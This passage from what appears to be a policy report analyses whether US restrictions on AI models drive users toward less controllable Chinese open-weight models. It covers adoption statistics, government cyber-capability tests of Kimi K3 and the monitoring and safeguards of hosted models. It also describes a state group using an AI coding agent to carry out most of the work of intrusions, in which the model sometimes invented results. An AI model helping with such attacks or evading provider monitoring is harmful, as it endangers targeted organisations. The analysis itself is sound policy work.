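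The four-point dip in June is about what one would expect if some customers spent less because Fable 5 was unavailable. It could equally be ordinary variation, since Anthropic's share was the same in April as in June. Vercel's figures cover a narrow group, customers who build commercial software, and they exclude discounts because the company values all use at published prices. They are still an independent check on OpenRouter's figures, and both show Anthropic growing during June.

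Fable 5 had only four days to build up use. It drew 22 requests on Vercel for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8, so most of Anthropic's customers there had not yet come to rely on it. *Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* cites the research firm Forrester's view that few businesses had built the model deeply into their work and that the direct loss was therefore limited. An order that withdrew a model after a year of use would displace far more users, who would find it much harder to wait for the model's return.

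According to *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, an August news report, the company's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the limits on Fable 5, and then recovered. Demand for the model stayed modest after it returned. Billing data from the payments company Ramp, which Willison reproduces, show that Opus 4.8 received 28% of business spending on Anthropic's models in July and Sonnet 4.6 received 8.3%, with Fable 5 third. Willison blames Fable 5's cost. Anthropic also capped the model's use within subscriptions and charged extra after 7 July, which may have reduced demand too. Either is a simpler explanation for low use than distrust of the United States.

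### Governments and firms on dependence

The order could still have a slower effect that would not show in June's traffic. Users may stay with American models for now but prepare to leave, because they have learned that Washington can switch off a service overnight. Before June this was a theoretical risk in most contracts. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, point out that allied governments and businesses lost access without notice and generally had no contractual remedy, because the provider was obeying the law.

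The strongest official reactions came from leaders of countries friendly to the United States. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Canada's prime minister argued against having only one option. The order also conflicted with the US government's own plans. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) describes a programme President Trump created in July 2025 to sell allies ready-made packages of American chips, software and models.

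Governments distrusted the supplier but still wanted the restricted models. Herrera and Nolan describe foreign governments and companies clamouring for access to Mythos, after Anthropic first released a version in April, to secure their own software. This mix of distrust and demand probably explains why the reactions were mostly calls for a backup, and why nobody proposed giving up American AI altogether.

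Some organisations presented new products as a way to end dependence on American models. Graylin and Rosenwasser list Rio de Janeiro's city government, which published an open model built on the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese developer Sakana, which advertised its Fugu Ultra as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". They treat both as responses to the order but give no evidence of when either project began. Sakana's product was also much smaller than the advertisement implies. *Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* describes it as a coordinating model with 7 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as GLM-5.2.

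Advice to businesses was mostly about keeping their systems running. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, written for the law firm's clients, recommended finding every program that called the withdrawn models and rerouting or disabling it. It mentioned Opus 4.8 as an available alternative and warned companies to check customer commitments and data rules before switching. A company that followed this advice might well have stayed with Anthropic, but it would also have had a list of every place where it depended on Anthropic, which would make it easier to leave later.

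Several think tanks went further than the evidence. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* asserts, without figures, that European and Asian customers "now look to other, less erratic sources". Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts only that countries may turn to Chinese AI. Such a shift would be plausible, since Chinese models were already spreading before June, but for the same reason their later growth can't be attributed to the order without a comparison.

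Woodward and Rogoyski compare the order with satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China all built or revived systems of their own. Europe did so despite decades of alliance with Washington. The comparison suggests that fear of losing access can lead governments to develop alternatives even when nobody cuts them off, though this takes years. It is a weaker guide to how controllable the alternatives to American AI will be, because Galileo, the European system, is run by European public bodies, while the cheapest substitute for an American AI model is a downloadable one that anyone can alter.

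They advise small and medium-sized countries to use a mix of measures, including negotiated guarantees of access, the ability to run models on domestic computers, open-weight models as a reserve, and shared regional projects. They doubt that most countries could train a leading model themselves, and they warn that Beijing could restrict later versions of the Chinese models in that reserve.

Concern about dependence outlasted the order, as Woodward and Rogoyski were still developing the argument in August. It is much less clear whether that concern changed what governments bought by the end of 2026. The spending figures run only to July and don't separate American customers from foreign ones. A lasting loss of trust would appear in foreign governments' contracts and in the models that foreign firms choose for new projects, which may take a year or more to change. Anthropic's share of spending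 recovered within a month, which is evidence against a sudden flight of customers, but most of those customers could have been Americans with no reason to fear the next order.

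## Adoption of Chinese open-weight models across countries and over time

The June order ended too soon to show how people adapt to living without American AI. But some countries have never had official access to it, and Chinese open-weight models have had about two years to spread. If lack of access pushes people toward these models, they should have spread furthest where American services are unavailable, and their growth should have sped up after restrictions rather than before them.

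### DeepSeek's share by country

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), the widest comparison between countries, estimates that in late 2025 DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, but little in North America and Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in any of those four countries. Microsoft notes that DeepSeek did best in places "where U.S. services face restrictions or where foreign tech access is limited".

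The Chinese figure provides little evidence about the effect of lost access, because DeepSeek is a domestic product there and the Chinese government itself blocks many foreign services. The argument therefore depends on Belarus, Cuba and Russia, where DeepSeek also has advantages unrelated to the absence of rivals. Its chatbot is free and needs no credit card. Several Chinese phone makers have also built DeepSeek into their phones' assistants, so some people get it without looking for it.

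Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use in Africa is two to four times higher than in other regions, and attributes this to the free service and promotion by partners such as the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. ChatGPT is available in most African countries, so price and promotion can evidently raise DeepSeek's share a good deal even without restrictions on access.

Hardly anyone in Belarus, Cuba or Russia had official access to an American chatbot, so a Russian who started using DeepSeek in 2025 was often choosing a first chatbot rather than replacing one that a new rule had taken away. The shares in these countries are therefore better evidence of what people choose when they have had no official service than of what users do when they lose one.

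Market shares also overstate DeepSeek's reach in countries where few people use AI. Suppose 10% of adults in one country use AI and 50% of those users use DeepSeek, while in another country the figures are 30% and 5%. DeepSeek's market share is ten times higher in the first country, but it reaches only about three times the share of adults (5% against 1.5%). None of the four countries ranked in the top 30 for AI use in late 2025, and in Costa Rica, which ranked 30th, 26.5% of working-age people used AI. If each person uses one chatbot, DeepSeek therefore reached at most about 11% of working-age Russians (43% of 26.5%).

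AI use has still grown in these countries. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion* (2026), the share of people using AI grew by 31% in Iran, 28% in Belarus and 25% in Russia between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, compared with about 18% worldwide. In Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, where people can use ChatGPT, it grew by about 26% and 25%. Restricted countries thus kept pace with their neighbours, which fits the claim that few people stop using AI when access is restricted, but the figures don't show which products people used.

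Microsoft's method adds some doubt about its estimates of DeepSeek's share. It adjusts data from its own products for each country's devices, operating systems and internet access. It describes these adjustments for AI use as a whole but doesn't separately explain how it calculated DeepSeek's share. Russians who reach ChatGPT through a VPN might appear to be in another country, which would inflate DeepSeek's share in Russia. Microsoft also competes with DeepSeek and holds a large stake in OpenAI, so it has a commercial interest in the idea that markets without American products adopt Chinese ones.

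Restrictions on DeepSeek may explain some of the low shares. Microsoft attributes DeepSeek's minimal use in South Korea to established alternatives that meet local needs, but South Korea, like Italy, had restricted the app. A comparison between Russia and South Korea therefore reflects both limits on American products in Russia and limits on DeepSeek in South Korea.

Even if lost access explained the entire gap, most of these users would still be using a hosted chatbot, which DeepSeek and the Chinese authorities can supervise.

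### The rise on OpenRouter

With OpenRouter's records, researchers can check whether use of Chinese models grew before or after restrictions. *State of AI*, the marketplace's December 2025 study, found that Chinese open-weight models handled as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, averaging 13% over the year to November. Their use jumped when developers released strong models, such as DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, and stayed higher afterwards.

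OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) extends the record to November 2026 but combines all open-weight models, including American ones. Others have published snapshots for the months in between. PixelMind AI, a news site, cites a CNBC figure of more than 60% for Chinese open models in May 2026. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, a post of 2 June, the investor Tunguz (2026) puts all open-weight models at 69.1% of the tokens he could classify.

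| Period | Models counted | Share of OpenRouter's tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024, lowest week | Chinese open-weight | 1.2% | *State of AI* |
| Year to November 2025, average | Chinese open-weight | 13% | *State of AI* |
| Week of 1 December 2025 | All open-weight | 31% | OpenRouter |
| May 2026 | Chinese open-weight | over 60% | PixelMind AI, from CNBC |
| Around 2 June 2026 | All open-weight | 69% | Tunguz |
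| Week of 23 November 2026 | All open-weight | 78% | OpenRouter |

The three figures for all open-weight models can be roughly compared. These models' share rose by 47 percentage points in a year, and 38 of those points came before Anthropic withdrew its models on 12 June.

Since the summer, news outlets have compared Chinese and American models week by week. Chinese models accounted for 61.2 trillion of 127 trillion tokens in the week to 13 September, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). They accounted for 86.7 of 172 trillion for 5–11 October, according to *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), a report in a Chinese state newspaper. For the week to 22 November, they accounted for 111 of 210 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

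Those figures work out to 48%, 50% and 53%. These are probably minimum shares, so they may not reflect a real fall from May's 60%. The November total covers only the six Chinese models among the nine most used. Another 80 trillion tokens went to models outside the top nine, many of them presumably Chinese.

Yicai Global described the week in its September report as the 20th in a row in which Chinese models had led American ones, and the week in its November report as the 30th. Both counts put the start of the run in the week that ended on 3 May, almost six weeks before the June order.

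### New work and old work

Closed models lost share on OpenRouter, but their use still grew. The marketplace handled 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. The shares above imply that closed models went from about 3.7 trillion tokens a week to 55 trillion, a 15-fold rise, while open-weight models went from 1.7 trillion to 195 trillion. Most open-weight use is therefore work that nobody was doing on the marketplace a year earlier. Some of it might have gone to closed models if cheap alternatives had not existed, but a restriction did not take it away from them.

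Much of the new usage comes from agents, programs that call a model many times to finish one task and reread their earlier steps each time. In October the average agent request contained 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for requests that OpenRouter classed as human. Agents accounted for 79% of tokens in November but only 21% of requests. One company that runs an agent overnight on a cheap model can use more tokens than thousands of people who ask an expensive model a few questions each.

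Measured by spending, closed models still lead, with nearly three-quarters of the money spent on OpenRouter. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026), an article on a Chinese state website, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of spending on software implementation in November and Kimi K3.1 Pro 10.1%, the two largest shares. Ali Ghodsi, who runs the data company Databricks, described the pattern behind this to CNBC, saying that companies send most of their work to a cheap Chinese model and pass only a small part to OpenAI or Anthropic, according to PixelMind AI.

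### Why OpenRouter is not the whole market

OpenRouter's customers switch models more readily than most AI users. The data don't include a bank with a direct OpenAI contract, for example, or people who use the ChatGPT app. Tunguz, who is enthusiastic about open models, acknowledges that they still handle only a fraction of AI use overall. On Vercel's rival service, open-weight models had 29% of tokens in June, less than half their share on OpenRouter.

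OpenRouter's data also exclude privately run copies, and counting them would raise the open-weight share. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than OpenRouter's, depending on whether one counts consumers, business contracts or private copies. The timing of the growth is more reliable than the size of the share, because only a sudden change in the coverage gaps could produce a false jump.

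National figures are even less certain because OpenRouter assigns each customer to a country by billing address. If an American company pays for its engineers in India, their use counts as American. More than half of use in the December 2025 study came from outside the United States, perhaps including people who cannot buy American models directly. Growth across the whole marketplace might therefore reflect some restrictions that began well before June 2026, so American firms are a better test.

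### American firms had a choice

Until June 2026, no government order had kept American firms from using the leading American models. Quartz (2026), drawing on CNBC, reports that Chinese models accounted for 4.5% of the tokens American companies used on OpenRouter in the first half of 2025. Their share exceeded 30% in every week from 8 February 2026 and had peaked at 46% by early July.

Later figures are higher but inconsistent. *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026) reports a record 58% for mid-July. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* cites Bloomberg for a figure of about 60%, and another estimate of 63% for the first week of July. The 63% figure can't be right if 46% was the peak until then and 58% was a record, so the sources must be using different measures. All of them show a small share in early 2025 and a large one by the summer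 of 2026.

Price is the simplest explanation. An OpenRouter analyst told CNBC that open Chinese models cost 60–90% less than their main American rivals. Minevich compares DeepSeek V4 Flash, at $0.14 per million input tokens, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at $5, although the two models differ in ability. Quality has also improved. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a general index of AI ability and cost 60% as much. Mozilla has campaigned for open software for decades, but it took the scores from an independent tester.

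Forkast, a news site, instead argues that businesses are turning to Chinese models to get around restrictions such as the US government's decision to limit OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved organisations. That limit may have affected some choices in the summer, but it can't explain the rise from 4.5% to more than 30% by early February. OpenAI was still releasing GPT-5.3-Codex that month, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not yet exist.

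### The House investigation

The most detailed account of why particular American firms chose Chinese models comes from an investigation that Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, Republicans who chair two House committees, opened in April 2026. They obtained documents and briefings from three companies and published the results in November. They concluded that American businesses are adopting Chinese models because the models are "inexpensive, customizable, and competitive with leading American systems" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

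IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarise what the companies told the investigators:

- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises some 250,000 support cases and calls.
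- The food delivery company DoorDash had put 25 Chinese model families to substantial use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing costs each. It estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately.
- Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, built its own model, Composer 2, on one from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

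Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer, so a count of Chinese companies' sales would not include their use. OpenRouter's data would also leave out any model that Airbnb runs on its own account. According to Bot Mutiny, the chairmen also reported that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model library over the previous year. In the ranking the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models. A firm that wanted to customise its own copy of a model therefore had few strong American options, regardless of export controls.

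The timing again counts against restrictions as the main cause. The committees wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere in April, two months before the order against Anthropic, and those companies must have begun using Chinese models even earlier. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that American and Chinese researchers mention Chinese open models in their papers at broadly similar rates, and attributed this to the models' usefulness and easy access.

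Three companies are a small sample, and the committees chose them because they used Chinese models. The chairmen also had no political reason to look for signs that American policy had driven firms away. One strength of their account is that it runs against their preferred policy. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk infrastructure, a ban that would be easier to defend if firms were careless or misled. Instead, the investigators found that firms had sensible commercial reasons for using the models.

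The low prices may result from state policy. The chairmen write that state funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. They also cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who described cheap exports as a way to create lasting dependence. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If prices rise, some users could switch away, though a firm may keep running a copy it has already downloaded.

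### Chip controls limit machines, not users

Since October 2022, the United States has barred exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Unlike a rule that cuts off users, these controls don't take any AI product away from people outside China, so there is no displaced use from which to calculate a leakage rate. Critics often cite the controls as proof that restrictions drive people to Chinese AI, but the controls can affect adoption outside China only by changing what Chinese developers build and how they distribute it.

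A shortage of chips could make Chinese models either less or more popular abroad. It makes strong models harder to train, which should make the models less attractive. But it might also lead developers to build models that are cheap to run, or to publish their weights so that foreign companies with more chips can run them, and both would make the models more popular. Minevich, an investor, argues that Chinese models became more popular abroad because Chinese laboratories "engineered around scarcity". Researchers at Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI, found that Chinese developers concentrate on models that need little computing power. This fits his explanation, but developers who wanted customers with ordinary computers would do the same.

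Jin and colleagues tried to test the connection with an event study, which compares activity shortly after an event with activity just before it. They used four American policy changes:

- the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which supported American chipmaking
- the first broad chip controls, in October 2022
- their expansion in October 2023
- a revision in December 2024

For each one, they counted how often developers copied ("forked") code repositories on GitHub into their own accounts. They compared repositories related to language models with other repositories, and activity they associated with China with activity they associated with the United States.

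Forks of language-model repositories rose by 0.143 per repository per week in the Chinese group and by 0.012 in the American one. The difference of 0.131 is roughly one extra fork of each repository every seven or eight weeks. The gap was widest around the events that limited access to advanced chips.

The study's main weakness is how it identifies countries. Jin and colleagues classified each fork by the hour it happened, counting those up to hour 17 as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time, and if the study does too, the "Chinese" hours include the whole working day in India and Europe and the morning in New York. They also cover 18 hours of the day, against six for the American group. If developers everywhere forked repositories evenly around the clock, the Chinese group would have three times as many forks, and the same percentage growth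 would produce a rise three times as large. The reported rises differ by a factor of 12, so the unequal hours can't explain the whole difference, but the Chinese group also includes forks from other countries.

Major AI releases also fall within the weeks they studied. Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator, came out two weeks after the CHIPS Act. OpenAI released the full version of its o1 model three days after the December 2024 revision, and DeepSeek released V3 later that month. Any of these could have led developers to copy AI code. Comparing language-model repositories with other software doesn't remove this problem, because a major AI release affects language-model repositories much more.

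Jin and colleagues claim only an association, and even a causal effect would be weak evidence about users elsewhere. Forks measure developers' interest in software that may be American, not whether companies in other countries choose Chinese models over closed ones.

They also found that Chinese research on efficient computing grew relative to American research after October 2022. But they compared numbers of papers without adjusting for the rapid growth in China's total output of AI papers over the same period, so the increase is weak evidence of a shift toward efficiency.

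### What the chip controls slowed

The controls did cost Nvidia money and limit Chinese developers' access to chips. Jin and colleagues cite a multibillion-dollar charge that Nvidia took on unsold stock after the US government required licences for its H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, an Nvidia chip made to comply with earlier limits. The controls probably also contributed to Moonshot's shortage of computing capacity after it released Kimi K3, which a company with unlimited access to the best chips could probably have avoided.

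Efforts to get around the controls are further evidence that the controls matter. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Chinese developers smuggle American chips and remotely use data centres in other countries. They would have little reason to take these risks if they could get all the computing power they needed at home. The Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to data centres in November 2026.

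How many months the controls delayed Chinese models is harder to show. Mozilla puts the gap between the best open and closed models at about four months, but developers who follow others usually lag somewhat even without chip controls. Mahmood (2026), in testimony for the America First Policy Institute, lists capital and talent alongside semiconductors among China's weaknesses, and nobody has separated their effects. The House chairmen add that it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models trail by six months in cybersecurity.

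China's support for open AI also began before the controls. Jin and colleagues trace it to a 2015 plan that encouraged open and collaborative innovation. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, explains that the approach suits China commercially because low prices attract developers, whose improvements attract more developers. By March 2026, people had built more than 100,000 models based on Alibaba's Qwen family. A company could want this kind of adoption even if it had unrestricted access to chips.

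### How much is left for restrictions to explain

On OpenRouter, restrictions on users can account for only a small part of the rise. If the June order caused all the growth in open-weight models' share after Tunguz's snapshot, it would account for 9 of the year's 47 percentage points, or about a fifth. Traffic in late June suggests a much smaller effect. Even if Anthropic would otherwise have kept its peak share and every token it lost went to a Chinese open model, the order shifted only about three percentage points of traffic to Chinese models, or 5% of the 60% share they already held in May.

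Restrictions may matter much more in Belarus, Cuba and Russia. Africa offers a rough comparison, because DeepSeek is also free and well promoted there but American chatbots are mostly available. If DeepSeek's share is about 5% in other regions, Microsoft's multiple of two to four implies a share of 10–20% in Africa. Subtracting that from DeepSeek's 43–56% share in the three countries leaves 23–46 points that restrictions might explain, or roughly half to four-fifths of the share. This is closer to an upper limit than a best guess, because it also includes the effects of payment sanctions, friendly relations with Beijing and local limits on Western services. The three countries have about 2% of the world's population, and most of their DeepSeek users use a hosted chatbot.

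There is no defensible estimate of how much chip controls contributed to the adoption of Chinese open-weight models. If Chinese developers would have published cheap models without the controls, the controls explain none of the adoption and may have slowed it. If the developers would have kept their models closed, the controls could explain much of it. China's earlier support for open software makes the first possibility more likely but doesn't prove it.

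The loosening of the controls may provide a better test of whether chip scarcity led Chinese developers to release their weights. The News reports that in December 2025 Washington approved exports of Nvidia's second-most advanced chip to China. Chinese models kept gaining users in the following months, but developers had probably planned many of those models before the new chips could arrive. If developers with better chips begin to withhold their weights, that would be the first good evidence that scarcity had this effect.

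## Tests of whether the alternatives are harder to control

Many people have switched to open-weight models for reasons unrelated to restrictions. A separate question, and the third link in the claim, is whether the alternatives are less controllable than the models people leave. Governments have tested this mainly for the risk that models help with cyberattacks.

### Three destinations

Someone who loses a supervised model can reach the same model indirectly, turn to a hosted model in another country, or run an open-weight model on their own machines. The parties who can still control that person's use differ in each case:

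| Destination | Who can monitor use | Who can limit it | Who can correct the model | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hosted model, through a VPN or a reseller | The developer, without knowing who the user is | The developer | The developer, for everyone at once | The developer, by closing the account |
| Foreign hosted model | The foreign company, and its government on request | The foreign company, by its own standards | The foreign company | The foreign company or its government |
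| Open-weight model run locally | Only the user | Only the user | The user, for one copy | Only the user |

Control weakens least when users reach the same service through a VPN, as some Italians did with ChatGPT. Resold access weakens it more, because a reseller opens accounts and sells their use to strangers. The developer still sees every request, but each account mixes many people's requests together, which makes it hard to notice if one of them is planning an attack.

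A foreign host has the same tools as an American one but decides for itself when to use them. An American investigator who wants a user's records from a Chinese company needs the Chinese government's help. The developer can also influence what the model tells people. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, scores models on how often they agree with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points (CAISI, 2025). Training puts some of that influence into the weights, so it can persist in a downloaded copy that no Chinese company can see.

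Running a model on one's own hardware is the least controllable alternative, but for the strongest models it is also the hardest to use. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), which is too many for most people to run themselves. Most users will therefore reach it through a company that can close their account.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI jointly tested K3 and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model's release. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, so the institutes must have used a hosted copy.

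The first test, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and tests whether it can turn each into a working attack. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering a crash to making the target run code of the attacker's choice. K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in this field, scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 did not reach the last and most serious stage on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

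The second test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. With only ten attempts, K3's one success is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 45%.

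UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Real networks are harder in several respects than the simulation used in the test, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the end that its designers had built in.

The institutes also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write attack code or carry out offensive operations. They tested a hosted copy, so this result applies to the second destination as well as the third. A foreign host may fail to refuse dangerous requests even when it could.

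### What the test could not compare

The institutes tested the American closed models with safeguards switched off to measure the most each could do. The public versions have safeguards, so an attacker chooses between a stronger model that may refuse and a weaker one that, on this evidence, won't.

Whether K3 is more dangerous than a closed model can depend on how well the closed model's safeguards work. As a rough example, suppose a closed model without safeguards completes the network attack 70% of the time and K3 completes it 10% of the time. If the safeguards on the public version stop 95% of attempts, an attacker succeeds with the closed model 3.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.05), so K3 is almost three times as dangerous. If the safeguards stop only half of attempts, the closed model succeeds 35% of the time and K3 is safer. The two are equally dangerous when the safeguards stop about 86% of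 attempts.

The harm from substitutes, r_s in the backfire condition, depends heavily on how good the safeguards were on the model people left. Nobody has published a test that measures this on the same tasks. The calculation also leaves out a second advantage of the hosted model, that a blocked attempt can alert its provider.

K3's overall cyber score is less certain than those of other models because the institutes based it on ExploitBench alone, which covers flaws in a single program. The other models' scores came from more tasks across more kinds of hacking. The institutes couldn't run their full set of tests on K3 because of how it was hosted.

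Leading models have also improved since July. On 1 December the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that two AI models had solved the hardest simulated attack AISI has built, which has no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The July scores for leading models, and the gap between them and K3, are therefore out of date.

### A shrinking gap

Government testers at CAISI found similar weaknesses in DeepSeek's models in 2025. The models were less capable than leading American ones and much more likely to comply with malicious requests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 and is the source of Commey's figure that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The Decoder, a technology news site,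 reports AISI's warning that defenders will have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

This lag limits both the good and the harm a restriction can do. If an open model matches a closed one within about six months, the developer's control over that level of hacking ability lasts about six months, whether or not a government cuts anyone off. A restriction that pushes people to open models in the meantime moves them to a weaker, unsupervised tool, but it doesn't create the uncontrolled ability, which would emerge anyway.

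The lag is an average over tasks and can vary widely between them. K3 got just over halfway through the simulated network but never completed an attack on V8. Switching to K3 would help an attacker a good deal in breaking into a neglected company network, but little in developing a new browser attack.

### Moonshot's filter

A developer can build one kind of control into an open model before release by leaving dangerous material out of its training. Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. According to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training.

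Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot saw hacking ability rise steadily as post-training increased. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks. It then compared the released model with a version trained with the security material included, using an internal test in which the model had to attack recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel.

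| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the filter | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the DeepSeek and K3 scores. On this test, post-training without the filter raised the score 57 points above K3's, and the filter removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. The released model is still far better at hacking than K3 was when the two governments tested it.

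The drop may also be smaller than it looks. All four percentages fit a test with 21 tasks, of which the models would have solved 19, 18, 17 and 7. If the test was that size, K3.1 Pro solved two fewer tasks with the filter, which could easily be chance. A test with 42 or 63 tasks would fit equally well and make the result somewhat firmer.

Unlike the safeguards on a hosted model, filtering a model's training data still has an effect after users download the weights, because they can't simply switch on knowledge the model never learned. But they can alter the model, so filtering makes misuse harder without ruling it out. A filter strong enough to keep the model from helping attackers would also make it less useful to defenders, and Moonshot itself argues that open models help people who check old code that rarely gets a security review.

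The company's principle is that an open-weight release should not be better at hacking than the best model already available. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. That standard protects against the best-equipped attackers, who may already have something better. It protects much less against opportunists, who find closed models hard to misuse and would gain from a free model that no one supervises.

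### Ordinary cybercrime

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin's (2026) account of the findings, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, attackers combine automated hacking software that security testers wrote to find weaknesses with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". One of these programs, Artex, was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

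The NCSC found that the weaknesses attackers exploited were not new. The software works faster than a person, searches more thoroughly and costs little to run on many targets at once. It is also noisy, so for now it is easy to detect. Standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

The NCSC's phrase about models and resellers covers two of the three destinations, but the agency did not estimate how many attackers use each. It also did not link the rise to any government restriction, and the rise began about two months after the American order on Anthropic's models ended. Even without government restrictions, criminals have a reason to avoid well-run hosted models, because the providers ban them.

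Criminals misuse hosted models as well. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarising a year of Anthropic's misuse reports, writes that AI let people with little skill work at the technical level of much more capable attackers. It cautions that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring.

Misuse figures are unreliable because providers monitor hosted models and report misuse, while private copies of open models produce no such reports. If a restriction moved a thousand fraudsters from Claude to private copies of GLM, reported misuse would fall, but actual misuse might rise.

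A restriction adds to this danger mainly by taking away the host's ability to monitor users and refuse requests. The amateurs in Commey's model depend on easy access, and the cloud companies that host open models can still refuse to serve them. A restriction therefore does the most damage when it leads people to run private copies instead of using those companies.

### Attacks by states

The clearest case of a state using AI in an attack involved a hosted American model. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it attributed with high confidence to the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. The group succeeded against a few of them. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the model did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, and people intervened at only a few decision points. The model sometimes invented results, so the operators had to check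 its work.

The group used Claude, an American model whose developer could monitor it, although it could have used Chinese models that nobody supervised. It probably judged Claude better for the job, which fits the joint test's finding that open models trail. Using Claude also allowed Anthropic to detect the campaign and expose its methods. If an American restriction had kept the group off Claude, it would have had a worse tool, but outsiders would probably have learned less about its activities.

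Keeping the newest models from a hostile state limits its abilities, while letting it use them under monitoring reveals its activity. These two kinds of control can therefore conflict, and which is worth more depends on how good the monitoring is. Anthropic said it detected the campaign in September 2025, after the group had already broken into some networks.

This danger depends little on whether a restriction moves ordinary users, such as a Belgian software firm, from Claude to Kimi. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC judged that, until 2027, only highly capable states would have the money, data and expertise to harness AI's full potential in advanced cyber operations. Most other groups would adapt commercial and open-source models. A highly capable state can run any open-weight model and train its own, and Beijing can in any case call on China's developers.

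The value of a restriction aimed at a state depends on how long it keeps the strongest models out of that state's reach, which in turn depends on preventing theft of the weights and on how quickly other developers catch up. The joint test suggests that in July 2026 a closed model was still well ahead of the best open one for the hardest attacks. Keeping a state away from such a model for a few months can be worthwhile even if the restriction sends many harmless users elsewhere. The restriction would have to be strict about intermediaries, since a state that buys resold access gets the same model as everyone else.

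### AI systems that act against their operators

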